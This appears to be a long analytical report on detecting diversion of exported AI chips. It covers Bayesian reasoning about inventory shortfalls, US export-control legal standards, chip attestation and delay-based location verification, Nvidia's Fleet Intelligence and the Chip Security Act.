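The delays had obvious causes. The US embassy in Kyiv had closed when Russia invaded, and the Pentagon had no procedure for inventories in a war zone until December 2022. Weapons often went to the front within days of arrival. Ukrainian forces had ten barcode scanners, all at logistics centres rather than at the front, where soldiers were firing the missiles.

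The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reports that the overdue share of items had fallen from 60% to 12% by 31 May 2024, although the total value had risen to $2.61 billion. Ukraine had begun submitting quarterly inventories, which American staff used to update the database. Some items were on hand, while others left the overdue list because Ukraine reported them as lost, damaged, destroyed or fired.

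Two-thirds of the items still overdue for inventory in April 2024 had arrived in 2022, and nobody had ever inventoried 91% of those. The DoD Office of Inspector General judged that many had probably been fired, lost or destroyed before Ukraine began formally recording fired weapons by serial number. This is plausible because more than half of the uncounted items were missiles and other single-use weapons, but it is still an inference because nobody could match their serial numbers to particular launches.

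The lists contained errors. Ukraine had reported 421 items as lost, destroyed or fired but later listed them as on hand. Other serial numbers were in Ukraine's inventories but not in the American database, including those of night-vision devices that the United States had supplied.

Reports of losses were also late. Ukraine had reported $62.2 million of tracked equipment as lost or destroyed by November 2023. For losses with a recorded date, the final report came an average of 301 days later, about ten times the permitted delay, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024).

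The January and June 2024 evaluations both state that determining whether anyone had diverted weapons was beyond their scope. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s aid to Ukraine poorly tracked and monitored despite improvements* quotes the January evaluation as saying that high rates of overdue inventories "may increase the risk of theft or diversion". That describes weak controls and doesn't allege that a diversion took place.

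US European Command has since said that the Pentagon has found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026), which covers April to June 2026. That finding excludes weapons that Russian troops captured in battle, although those weapons are now in the hands of a US adversary. In 2024 the command disagreed with a recommendation to review Ukraine's loss reports for signs of capture or misuse, which it regarded as a programme change that needed another agency's approval. An organisation that examines few of its losses closely is less likely to find evidence of diversion.

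### What carries over to chips

Much of the mathematics used to account for nuclear material doesn't apply to chips, because chips can be counted. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero for countable items, and any other result indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake. A company can't attribute 250 missing accelerators to a 2% measurement error.

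Biased records cause a similar problem for chips and plutonium. The false shortfall of 3 kg a year in the plutonium example adds up over time, just as unrecorded scrapped chips do. In both cases an auditor has to find the faulty procedure, because comparing the total with a threshold will eventually produce an alarm whether or not anyone took anything.

Searches for missing chips should be easier to settle than searches for missing plutonium, because chips have serial numbers. The Tokai operator reduced its total shortfall by scraping plutonium from its glove boxes, but no one could tell which year's shortfall a particular gram belonged to. If inspectors find a chip in a storeroom, they can use its serial number to confirm that it is one of the missing chips, provided that the chip is genuine and the label belongs to it.

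Iraq's experience is a reason to be strict about destruction records. Scrapped accelerators leave remains, unlike liquid poured into the ground, so a company can keep those remains until an auditor has seen them. If it shreds accelerators without a witness, it may be unable, as Iraq was, to prove that it destroyed them. An export agency could then reasonably penalise the company for breaking a record-keeping condition, but it should not announce that the chips are in China.

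The lesson of the IAEA's failure before 1991, that a perfect count of declared items says little about undeclared ones, carries over almost unchanged.

Ukraine's missiles resemble accelerators most closely because they are expensive, portable and have serial numbers. If an agency reports that it hasn't checked 40% of exported chips on time, that shows a weakness in its inspections but doesn't establish that 40% of the chips are missing. The main difference is that armies use missiles up, while the large majority of accelerators should still exist several years after delivery. A chip that nobody has been able to find for a year in a Malaysian data centre is also harder to explain than a Javelin that vanished near the front in 2022, because the data centre isn't in a war zone.

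None of these cases ended with proof that missing material had been diverted, but that doesn't show diversion is rare. These cases are famous because the quantities were large, the politics were important or the answer took years to find. They leave out thousands of small gaps that clerks resolved within a week and an unknown number of thefts that nobody noticed, so they can't be used to estimate the probability that a given shortfall is an innocent error or a diversion.

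Some thefts never cause a visible shortfall. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. He took so little each time that the loss stayed within the institute's normal allowance for waste. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him with neighbours suspected of an unrelated theft.

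## How much a shortfall should change a judgement

To estimate how likely it is that someone diverted the chips missing from a particular data centre, an auditor can compare how often diversion would produce a similar shortfall with how often other causes would. The auditor can't infer this likelihood from famous cases such as Tokai and Iraq.

### Comparing the explanations

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 10,000 accelerators on its register. Inspectors find 9,200, and three months later the same 800 are still absent. They would fill 100 complete servers, all of the newest model. The company says the servers are in boxes at a warehouse across town.

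The auditor estimates the chance that each explanation would produce a gap of this kind. The percentages are as invented as the rest of the example:

| Explanation | Chance of such a gap | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Record error | 1% | One false delivery record could add 100 servers of one model, but someone should have noticed when the invoice came |
| Delay or storage | 2.5% | New servers often wait for power or space, though seldom for three months |
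| Ordinary loss | 0.1% | Chips fail one at a time, and a theft this large should leave a police report |
| Lawful transfer that nobody recorded | 1.4% | Companies move and lease whole servers, but the other site should have a surplus |
| Diversion | 30%, if someone at the site is diverting chips | A smuggler would want new, complete servers, but many would take fewer or leave replicas |

If nobody is diverting chips, the innocent causes together give a 5% chance of a gap like this. If someone is, the chance is 30%. The gap is therefore six times as probable with diversion as without it, which is a likelihood ratio of 6.

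The probability of diversion also depends on the prior, which is how probable diversion was before anyone counted the chips. A gap that is six times as likely at a diverting site as at an honest one therefore doesn't make diversion six times as probable as innocence. Suppose the prior was 5%. Out of 2,000 data centres like this one, 100 would be diverting chips, and 30 of those would show the gap. So would 95 of the 1,900 honest ones. Of the 125 sites with the gap, 30 would be diverting chips, or 24%. This updated probability is called the posterior.

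The same calculation is quicker with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

A prior of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 19, and 6 ÷ (6 + 19) is 24%.

Storage or delay accounts for half of the remaining 76% probability that the explanation is innocent, which gives it a probability of 38%. It is still the most probable single explanation because diversion, although it fits the gap much better, is rarer to begin with.

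Now suppose the inspectors ask to see the warehouse and the company refuses. Honest companies sometimes refuse too, because a landlord objects or a lawyer worries about trade secrets. If 15% of honest companies with such a gap would refuse and 45% of diverting ones would, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds of diversion rise from 6:19 to 18:19, which is a probability of about 49%.

A month later the company changes its mind. The inspectors open the boxes, switch on the servers and match all 800 chips to the register. An honest company might have a 50% chance of passing this check, since it could be wrong about where its servers are. If a diverting company has a 1% chance, perhaps by borrowing genuine chips and faking their identities, the likelihood ratio is 1/50 and the probability of diversion falls from 49% to about 2%.

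The auditor could have started from a different prior. Here is the same sequence for three of them:

| Prior | After the shortfall | After the refusal | After the successful warehouse count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 24% | 49% | 2% |
| 20% | 60% | 82% | 8% |

Two auditors who agree about every piece of evidence could therefore disagree after the refusal about whether diversion is likely. They would nearly agree again after the warehouse count, because a likelihood ratio of 1/50 outweighs most of the difference in their priors.

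How much a passed count lowers the probability of diversion depends heavily on the quality of the count, though. If the inspectors only read the stickers on the boxes, a diverter with a month to prepare might pass half as often as an honest company. The likelihood ratio would then be 1/2, and the probability would fall only from 49% to about 32%.

### Where the numbers come from

An auditor can't look up the prior probability that a particular company is diverting chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China made up roughly 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. This gives some idea of how common smuggling is, but it is a share of computing capacity, not of companies. The prior is probably well below 3% for a large American cloud provider and far above it for a new reseller with no data centre and no known customers.

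Even the 3% depends partly on a guess about how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that reporters and officials have detected between 10% and 80% of chip smuggling, with a median of 25%. Nobody has measured this rate, so Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Likelihood ratios are also judgements, so an auditor should try several. With a prior of 5%, a ratio of 2 gives a posterior of about 10%, and a ratio of 20 gives about 51%. An auditor who can't choose between those ratios should report a range of 10% to 51%, and needs better evidence to narrow it. The arithmetic is still useful because it requires the auditor to write down how often an honest company would have the same gap, a step that people who suspect a company tend to skip.

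In its database of alleged smuggling, Epoch AI gives more weight to an indictment than to investigative reporting. For the Super Micro indictment, it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers were diverted. For Megaspeed, where the evidence was press reports of a gap between imports and a count, it allows for anything from zero to 50,000 chips. Including zero is sensible, because recording all 50,000 as smuggled would assume that smuggling explains the whole gap.

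### Common errors

The most common mistake is to treat an unexplained shortfall as diversion. An investigator who announced diversion at all 125 sites with the gap would wrongly accuse 95 honest companies. "Unexplained" means only that the investigator doesn't know the cause, which may be a lost transfer note. In Iraq, most of the apparently missing weapons were eventually put down to incomplete records.

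Investigators can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a newspaper quotes a former employee who says the 800 chips went to China, and the auditor gives this a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the 24% to 56%. If a second newspaper publishes the same employee's story and the auditor multiplies the odds by 4 again, the probability rises to 83%. It should have stayed at 56%, because there is still only one witness.

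Separate reports of smuggling can count the same chips, and the overlap is often hard to see. The Financial Times reported that smugglers had moved over $1 billion of AI chips to China between April and July 2025, and it repeatedly mentioned servers made by Super Micro. The Super Micro indictment covers part of the same period. Epoch AI points out that nobody outside the investigation can tell how many servers appear in both, so adding the two amounts could overstate the total.

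Two facts can also have a common cause. A badly run company may both lose track of its servers and turn inspectors away, so the ratio for the refusal has to compare honest and diverting companies that already have a shortfall. If nearly all honest companies with chaotic records refuse visits, a refusal by a company with chaotic records is very weak evidence of diversion.

Inspectors usually visit companies that already look suspicious, so the diversion rate they find can overstate the rate among ordinary buyers. Suppose BIS checks 100 buyers with concealed owners and finds diversion at 20. An auditor who uses that 20% as the prior for an ordinary data centre would conclude from the shortfall that diversion is 60% likely. If the rate among ordinary buyers is 1%, the correct probability is 6%.

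A prior of 20% may be fair for one of the suspicious buyers, but it already accounts for the concealed ownership, so the auditor can't count the ownership again as further evidence. Similarly, if a gap in trade data led inspectors to the site, finding the same gap there adds less evidence than it seems to.

A clean count can be as misleading as a gap. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone has replaced 1% of a site's chips with replicas, and an inspector checks 297 chips without finding anything wrong. If the check would identify every replica inspected, the probability of diversion falls to about 1%. If it would identify one in ten, the inspection had a 26% chance of finding at least one replica, and the probability of diversion falls only to about 16%.

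### Five claims that need different evidence

So far we have treated "diversion" as a single possibility, but an accusation against a company usually contains several claims, and an inventory gap directly supports only the earliest of them. The probabilities in this table are again invented. Each is the chance that the claim on its row and all the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond the shortfall | Probability |
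|---|---|---|
| Chips are missing | A second count, checked serial numbers, invoices showing that the chips arrived | 95% |
| They left the site | Gate records, camera footage, a carrier's collection note, searches of storerooms | 76% |
| They crossed a border | Customs or carrier records from the other side, or the chips themselves abroad | 46% |
| A named party received them | A delivery receipt, a payment, or the serial numbers in that party's racks | 23% |
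| Someone knew the transfer was unlawful | Messages, false documents, instructions to hide the chips, testimony | 16% |

The probability falls from 95% to 16% even though no single step is unlikely. The calculation assumes an 80% chance that the chips left the site if they are missing, a 60% chance that they crossed a border if they left, a 50% chance that the named party received them if they crossed, and a 70% chance that someone knew if that party received them. People who move from "800 chips are missing" to "the company smuggled 800 chips to China" are making all of these claims at once.

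Evidence can also come from a chip's destination. If an investigator reads a genuine serial number from a working chip in Shanghai, and the Malaysian site's records show that the site once held that chip, this establishes that the chip left the site and crossed a border. It doesn't establish that the other 799 did, or that the export was unlawful.

The Super Micro indictment shows that a claim that servers were sold can be much stronger than a claim that they crossed a border. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers but explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, although it also alleges that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there. Epoch AI warns more generally that some chips sent towards China may never have arrived.

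Knowledge of a diversion is usually the hardest claim to prove, because a company can ship to a smuggler without knowing it. HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞* reports that Singapore's police found too little evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had made false statements when buying servers, though they warned her for deliberately playing down her role in the company.

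US export rules define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday usage does, which makes the claim somewhat easier to prove. In a proposed rule, BIS quoted its definition as including "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". An investigator can infer this awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts they knew or deliberately avoided learning others. NYU notes that the wording has been in the rules since 1996 and that it targets wilful blindness.

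The rules don't give a number for "high probability", so an exporter can't compare it with a posterior of 24% or 49%. The standard also concerns what a particular person was aware of. A shortfall that inspectors discover in June is not evidence that the exporter knew anything when it shipped the chips in January, unless the exporter had its own warnings.

### What each decision requires

How much evidence is enough depends on what an official or exporter wants to do with it. The possible steps run from asking another question to sending someone to prison, and US law has a different standard for each:

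| Decision | Standard |
|---|---|
| Further inquiry | A "red flag", meaning an abnormal circumstance that suggests an improper use, user or destination |
| Sales hold | An unresolved red flag, knowledge of a violation, or a notice from BIS |
| Licence refusal | The review policy for that destination or customer |
| Listing for risk | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that there is involvement or a significant risk |
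| Civil penalty | A violation, proved after notice and a formal hearing |
| Conviction | A wilful violation, proved beyond reasonable doubt |

In its red-flag guidance, BIS tells exporters to look for any abnormal circumstances in a transaction. A shortfall of 800 chips at a customer's data centre is clearly abnormal if the customer is ordering more. Avellar and Grunewald add that exporters may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information, so a seller can't protect itself by declining to read an audit of its customer.

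An exporter that has seen a red flag may have to stop the sale until it has an answer. The November 2026 rule explicitly requires this when a data centre can't or won't give enough information about its customers, according to The National Law Review. Refusing to let inspectors into a warehouse is different, but it seems clearly abnormal.

BIS can also stop sales without naming the customer publicly. Under the same rule, it can tell a company that certain items pose an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to a restricted data centre, and require a licence for them. Some of its other rules let it send an exporter a notice about a specific customer or address.

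A seller doesn't need any of these powers to stop doing business with a customer. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). That was about 17 months before the US government listed the company.

How much a shortfall should affect a licence decision depends largely on where the chips are going. A&O Shearman describes a presumption of denial for most transactions involving China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and a presumption of approval for certain other destinations and the United Arab Emirates. If officials start from denial, an unexplained shortfall at the applicant's existing site is unlikely to change their decision. If they start from approval, the shortfall may be the main argument against the licence, and they would need to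 decide how much weight to give it.

The Entity List is BIS's public list of organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. BIS can list an organisation when there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy (BIS, 2025). BIS therefore doesn't have to establish that a violation has happened. In November 2026 it listed Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, as a significant diversion risk, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

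The "specific and articulable facts" standard still rules out some arguments, such as one based only on the estimate that 24% of similar sites with such a gap are diverting chips. That statistic is about other companies, whereas the missing serial numbers, the refused visit and a false address are facts about this one. Export Compliance Daily reported that when BIS listed a group of firms in October 2024, it said they had acted as front companies or procurement agents for a Pakistani organisation already on the list. That is a claim about a particular relationship, which the firms could try to rebut.

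A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes with the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. According to BIS (2024), the committee can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. BIS says the committee can also list an address without a name, for example if several listed companies use it. Anyone else at that address then falls under the same restrictions.

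Civil penalties require a violation, not just a risk of one. Under the U.S. Code, BIS's parent department can fine a violator up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction for each violation. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the larger amount applies, and the accused must first receive notice and a formal agency hearing. In such hearings, the government ordinarily must show that its case is more likely true than not, as the Supreme Court held in Steadman v. SEC (1981).

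The part of the Code on civil fines doesn't mention wilfulness, but some of the underlying export rules require knowledge, and BIS has begun to use the full definition of knowledge. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with an exporter of chip-design software over sales to China. The company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and settled with BIS, and the BIS settlement depended on what the company had "reason to know".

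A criminal conviction carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. To convict, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person acted "willfully", so even a perfect inventory can establish only a small part of their case.

In the invented example, the 24% probability after the count clearly justifies a visit to the warehouse. The 49% after the refusal seems enough for a seller to stop deliveries, and BIS might have enough specific facts for a listing, but 49% isn't enough for a fine. If the auditor had started with a prior of 20% and reached 82%, even that wouldn't necessarily be enough, because much of the 82% would come from an assumption about companies of this type, and a penalty needs evidence of what this company did.

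### Whether to act on weak evidence

The chips may be gone by the time diversion is proven. The Super Micro indictment came almost a year after the three weeks in which the largest alleged shipments left for China. Punishing smugglers afterwards doesn't recover the servers. Stopping the next delivery is one of the few steps that prevents a loss, and it has to happen while the evidence is still incomplete.

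Senator Maria Cantwell made a version of this argument in a letter of 15 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that she accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated national-security warnings. The Commerce and Justice departments replied in their joint statement that Commerce had been investigating since 2024.

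A simple comparison helps to show when acting early makes sense. Let p be the probability of diversion, H the harm that the action prevents if the company is diverting chips, and C the cost of the action if the company is honest. Acting is worthwhile if

**p × H > (1 − p) × C**

Suppose the Malaysian company has ordered 500 more chips, and a hold would delay them by 30 days. If the company is honest and earns $2 an hour from each chip, the delay costs it about $720,000. At a 24% probability of diversion, the hold is worthwhile if keeping 500 chips from a prohibited buyer is worth more than about $2.3 million to the government. The chips would cost about $15 million at $30,000 each, so a government that takes its export controls seriously would probably decide that the hold is worthwhile.

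But if listing the company destroyed a business worth $300 million, the same 24% probability would justify it only if the listing prevented harm worth about $950 million. Either the evidence would have to be much stronger or the threat much larger.

This comparison leaves out other harms. A hold alerts a smuggler, which may ruin an investigation that could have found the buyer. And if a company that reports 130 missing chips is publicly accused, managers at honest companies will have a reason to correct their own registers quietly before the auditor comes, which will make later shortfalls harder to find.

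Listed companies may also dispute the facts. One of the six other firms that BIS listed with Megaspeed was a unit of Alibaba. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said the unit had never diverted restricted chips. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because BIS doesn't have to prove its case in court before it lists a company.

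BIS can reverse a listing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* describes how BIS removed one Chinese entity and six aliases of another after receiving information about how the aliases were related and promises of better compliance. But removal requires a unanimous vote, which makes it harder than listing, and a company that can't buy chips in the meantime may go out of business before it is removed.

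The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for a short hold than for a listing. A hold should have an end date, and the seller should tell the customer what would lift it, such as opening the warehouse for inspection. An honest company can usually do that in a few days, but a smuggler would first have to find 800 genuine chips. If the customer refuses or stalls, the seller gains evidence that the original count couldn't provide.

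## Follow-up checks that tell the explanations apart

The Malaysian company in the last example says its 800 missing accelerators are in boxes across town. Recounting its racks can't test that claim, so the auditor needs a check whose result depends on where the missing chips are. Visiting the site and opening the boxes would work, but some other checks cost far less, and a few work even if the company won't cooperate.

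### Asking a chip to identify itself

In attestation, an auditor's computer sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the computer checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. Someone who has only copied a serial-number sticker can't produce the signature without the key, and can't replay an old answer because the random number changes each time.

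Nvidia's version also checks the chip's firmware and settings. According to Nvidia's introduction to its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, a small program on the server collects measurements of both, signed by the chip. Another Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

Attestation is very good at telling a genuine chip from a replica, because a non-working replica can't sign anything. In the earlier example with 500 replicas among 50,000 chips, asking a sample of 297 to attest would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one replica. Attestation also exposes double entries in a register, since two entries for the same chip lead to the same key.

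A chip's signed reply to a number sent over the internet doesn't show where the chip is, because a chip in Shanghai can sign the number just as well as one in Malaysia. An inspector standing in front of a rack should therefore switch the machine off and see whether the signed replies stop.

Genuine chips can fail Nvidia's check because it also looks for untampered, up-to-date software. A server with old firmware, for example, may not pass. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* list a separate error for when a protocol that attestation needs is unavailable. An auditor should fix such problems and repeat the test before suspecting a replica.

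The biggest limitation is that the chip has to be running. Intel, whose attestation service passes requests on to Nvidia's, explains that the evidence comes from the driver (the software that operates the chip) on the same server. A boxed chip can't be checked this way because no driver is running. Neither can a broken chip or one without a network connection, and a smuggler's customer would presumably block the request.

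Silence from the 800 chips is therefore almost no evidence either way, because all of them will be silent if they are in boxes and perhaps 98% will be if they are in China. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so the probability of diversion stays at 24%.

A chip's failure to respond is stronger evidence of diversion when the company says the chip is running. Even then, some chips will be offline for ordinary reasons. At the availability Cui and colleagues measured on Delta, about two chips in a sample of 297 would not respond at any given moment, but those two should respond within days or have a repair order.

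Cloud customers already use commercial attestation to check a machine before sending it confidential data. Export officers could use it too, but they would need another method for older chips such as the A100.

### How far away a chip can be

Delay-based location verification adds a clock to attestation. A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond, and no signal in the fibre can go faster. The delay therefore sets a maximum distance:

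**maximum distance = round-trip time × speed in fibre ÷ 2**

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km round trip, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It could be much closer, because congestion, indirect cables and the time the chip takes to sign the reply all add delay. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, a chip beside the landmark could appear to be up to 500 km away.

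How useful this is depends on where the landmark is. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory to Singapore, is nearly 2,000 km away, but the Chinese border is only about 140 km from Hanoi.

| Round trip | The chip is within | Rules out China from Singapore? | Rules out China from Hanoi? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Yes | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Yes | No |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | No | No |

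To show that a chip is in China, the investigator needs a fast reply to a nearby landmark. A 2-millisecond reply to Hong Kong would put the chip within 200 km of the city, an area that contains only Chinese territory and sea. A 25-millisecond reply to Singapore wouldn't be enough, because the chip could be in Malaysia with a bad connection.

A verifier can reduce false alarms by sending many requests and keeping the fastest reply. If congestion delays half of all replies, it will delay ten in a row only about 0.1% of the time, provided the delays are independent. Repeating requests won't help if the data centre has changed its internet provider. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that such a change can make a stationary chip look as if it has moved, and recommends treating a sudden change as a reason to investigate.

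Delay-based location methods are harder to cheat than GPS, which someone can fake for about $200 and may not work indoors. They are also less precise. IAPS estimates their precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, compared with 3 to 100 metres for GPS. That is often enough to tell countries apart, but not two buildings in the same city.

IAPS's main worry about cheating is dark fibre, private cable that avoids the congestion of the public internet. It can mislead a verifier who assumes that signals move at ordinary internet speeds. If the verifier assumes half the speed of light in fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds implies that the chip is within 500 km, but a chip 900 km away could reply in that time over a private line. Using the full speed of light in fibre prevents this error by raising the limit to 1,000 km, although the larger circle may include another country. A very cautious verifier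 would allow 1,500 km, since radio signals through air are about 50% faster than light in fibre.

Any valid reply from a chip that is missing from its rack is useful. If one of the 800 replies to a query from Singapore in 3 milliseconds, it has not been scrapped or boxed, and it is not in China. It may have moved to another data centre in the region, with or without permission, and the company should be able to say which data centre.

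Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smuggling typically happens in transit, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay checks offer little visibility during shipping and warehousing. An exporter could partly address this by requiring every chip to respond to one check within a set period, such as 60 days after delivery. It could then ask to see the chips that had not responded, some of which would be honest buyers' spares.

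IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. For a larger network, Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the highest annual figure is less than half the value of the 800 missing chips at the Earthmade price. A demonstration with H100s used existing Google servers rather than new ones.

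Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective but list it as novel, meaning that nobody yet uses it to verify exports. According to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that the method was the most effective and economical approach, but that it gives an alert only after the smuggling has happened.

An IP address is a more easily obtained clue to location. Nvidia's terms for its attestation services allow the company to collect a customer's IP address and the certificates that identify each chip. But IAPS considers address-based methods insecure. A chip in Shanghai can send its traffic through a server in Singapore, and a data centre in Malaysia can route its traffic through China. An address in China is a good reason to run a delay check, but it doesn't establish where the chip is.

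### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a working version of these checks. In December 2025, Nvidia described it as an optional service that customers would install to monitor their chips' health. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*, Reuters reported at the time that Nvidia had built a way to estimate which country a chip is in from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, starting with its Blackwell generation.

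On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the previously optional service for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. The requirement announced on 30 November does not cover American companies, or foreign universities and other foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds.

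TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. Nvidia could refuse further sales, but that would do little to deter a shell company that planned to order only once.

The program on each server reports which chips the server holds, their power use, temperature and faults, and whether they pass attestation, which the service runs daily or on demand. Customers see the results on a dashboard. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits.

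What Nvidia itself sees is less clear. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites TechCrunch's report that the tool "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and can't find smuggled stock on its own. But according to Nvidia's technical introduction, the program streams data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Both could be true if Nvidia hosts the data without examining individual customers' chips, but BIS would need to know more precisely what Nvidia sees before relying on the tool.

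Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20 million or so frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist, a total that includes other companies' chips. The service can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

Fleet Intelligence's reports could still be useful to an auditor. Customers can request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which makes it hard for them to alter the list afterwards, but the signature doesn't show that the list is complete. The operator decides which machines to enrol, following the steps in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, and can later delete them. A machine that the operator never enrolled will not appear as missing.

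Software errors can create false gaps too. An earlier version of the program failed to send a server's initial inventory if the driver's management software could not detect one of the server's chips. One faulty chip in an eight-chip server could have made all eight appear missing from the inventory. Another bug gave duplicate serial numbers to some of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which an auditor could have mistaken for evidence of copied labels. Nvidia has fixed both bugs.

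The auditor should also ask for data early, because Nvidia's default retention period is 365 days and the record of a chip that stopped responding 14 months ago may be gone. Another setting automatically removes machines that have been offline for a chosen period, but those machines still appear in inventory reports, and Nvidia keeps a log of the removals. If the 800 chips were ever switched on, that log is a good place to look for them.

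### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* lists three main provisions in the committee's version. The Commerce Department would have to require location verification for advanced chips, chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards.

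The bill as introduced doesn't specify how chipmakers should verify location, so delay-based checks are one option. The bill would take effect 180 days after enactment. Transformer reports that critics call this timeline unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Supporters reply that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, and IAPS estimates that companies could introduce the system in as little as six months.

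By November 2026 the Senate had put the bill in its version of the annual defence act. The Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final act. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland cites unnamed people who said the text had changed very little. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

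Supporters of location checks argue that BIS has too few people to follow chips through long chains of resellers, and that it could use the checks to decide where to send its staff. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says China's AI capabilities rely heavily on American technology and smuggled chips. The White House's July 2025 AI plan called for the government to explore location verification.

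Nvidia has objected mainly to chip features that users can't control. In August 2025 it argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and would harm American interests. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that the company distinguished kill switches from optional software that users control. Nvidia also worries that foreign customers who distrust tracked chips will buy from Chinese competitors such as Huawei. Industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, have called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a feasibility study.

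The kill-switch argument against this bill is weak, because a delay check doesn't require a way to turn the chip off. The argument applies much better to another bill that Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce in early 2027. According to ynet, that bill would let chips run only with a valid licence. The worry about foreign customers is harder to dismiss, since a buyer may object to any compulsory reporting to an American company.

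Claims that tracking isn't feasible have become less convincing. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately admitted that the company could track its chips' locations, though they would not commit to this in writing. This is one politician's account of closed meetings, but Nvidia's November announcement also relies on location checks. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* suggests that the announcement may address some of the lawmakers' concerns.

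If the act passes, chips that stop responding without explanation could become more informative, depending on the rules that Commerce writes. A company whose chips were required to respond regularly would need to explain why 800 had stopped. It could still say that they were in boxes, and someone would have to inspect them in person to confirm it.

### Comparing purchases with power and space

An auditor can also ask whether a buyer could run everything it has bought. Each server needs electricity, cooling and a place in a rack, so a very large order should match a very large power connection:

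**power needed = number of servers × power per server**

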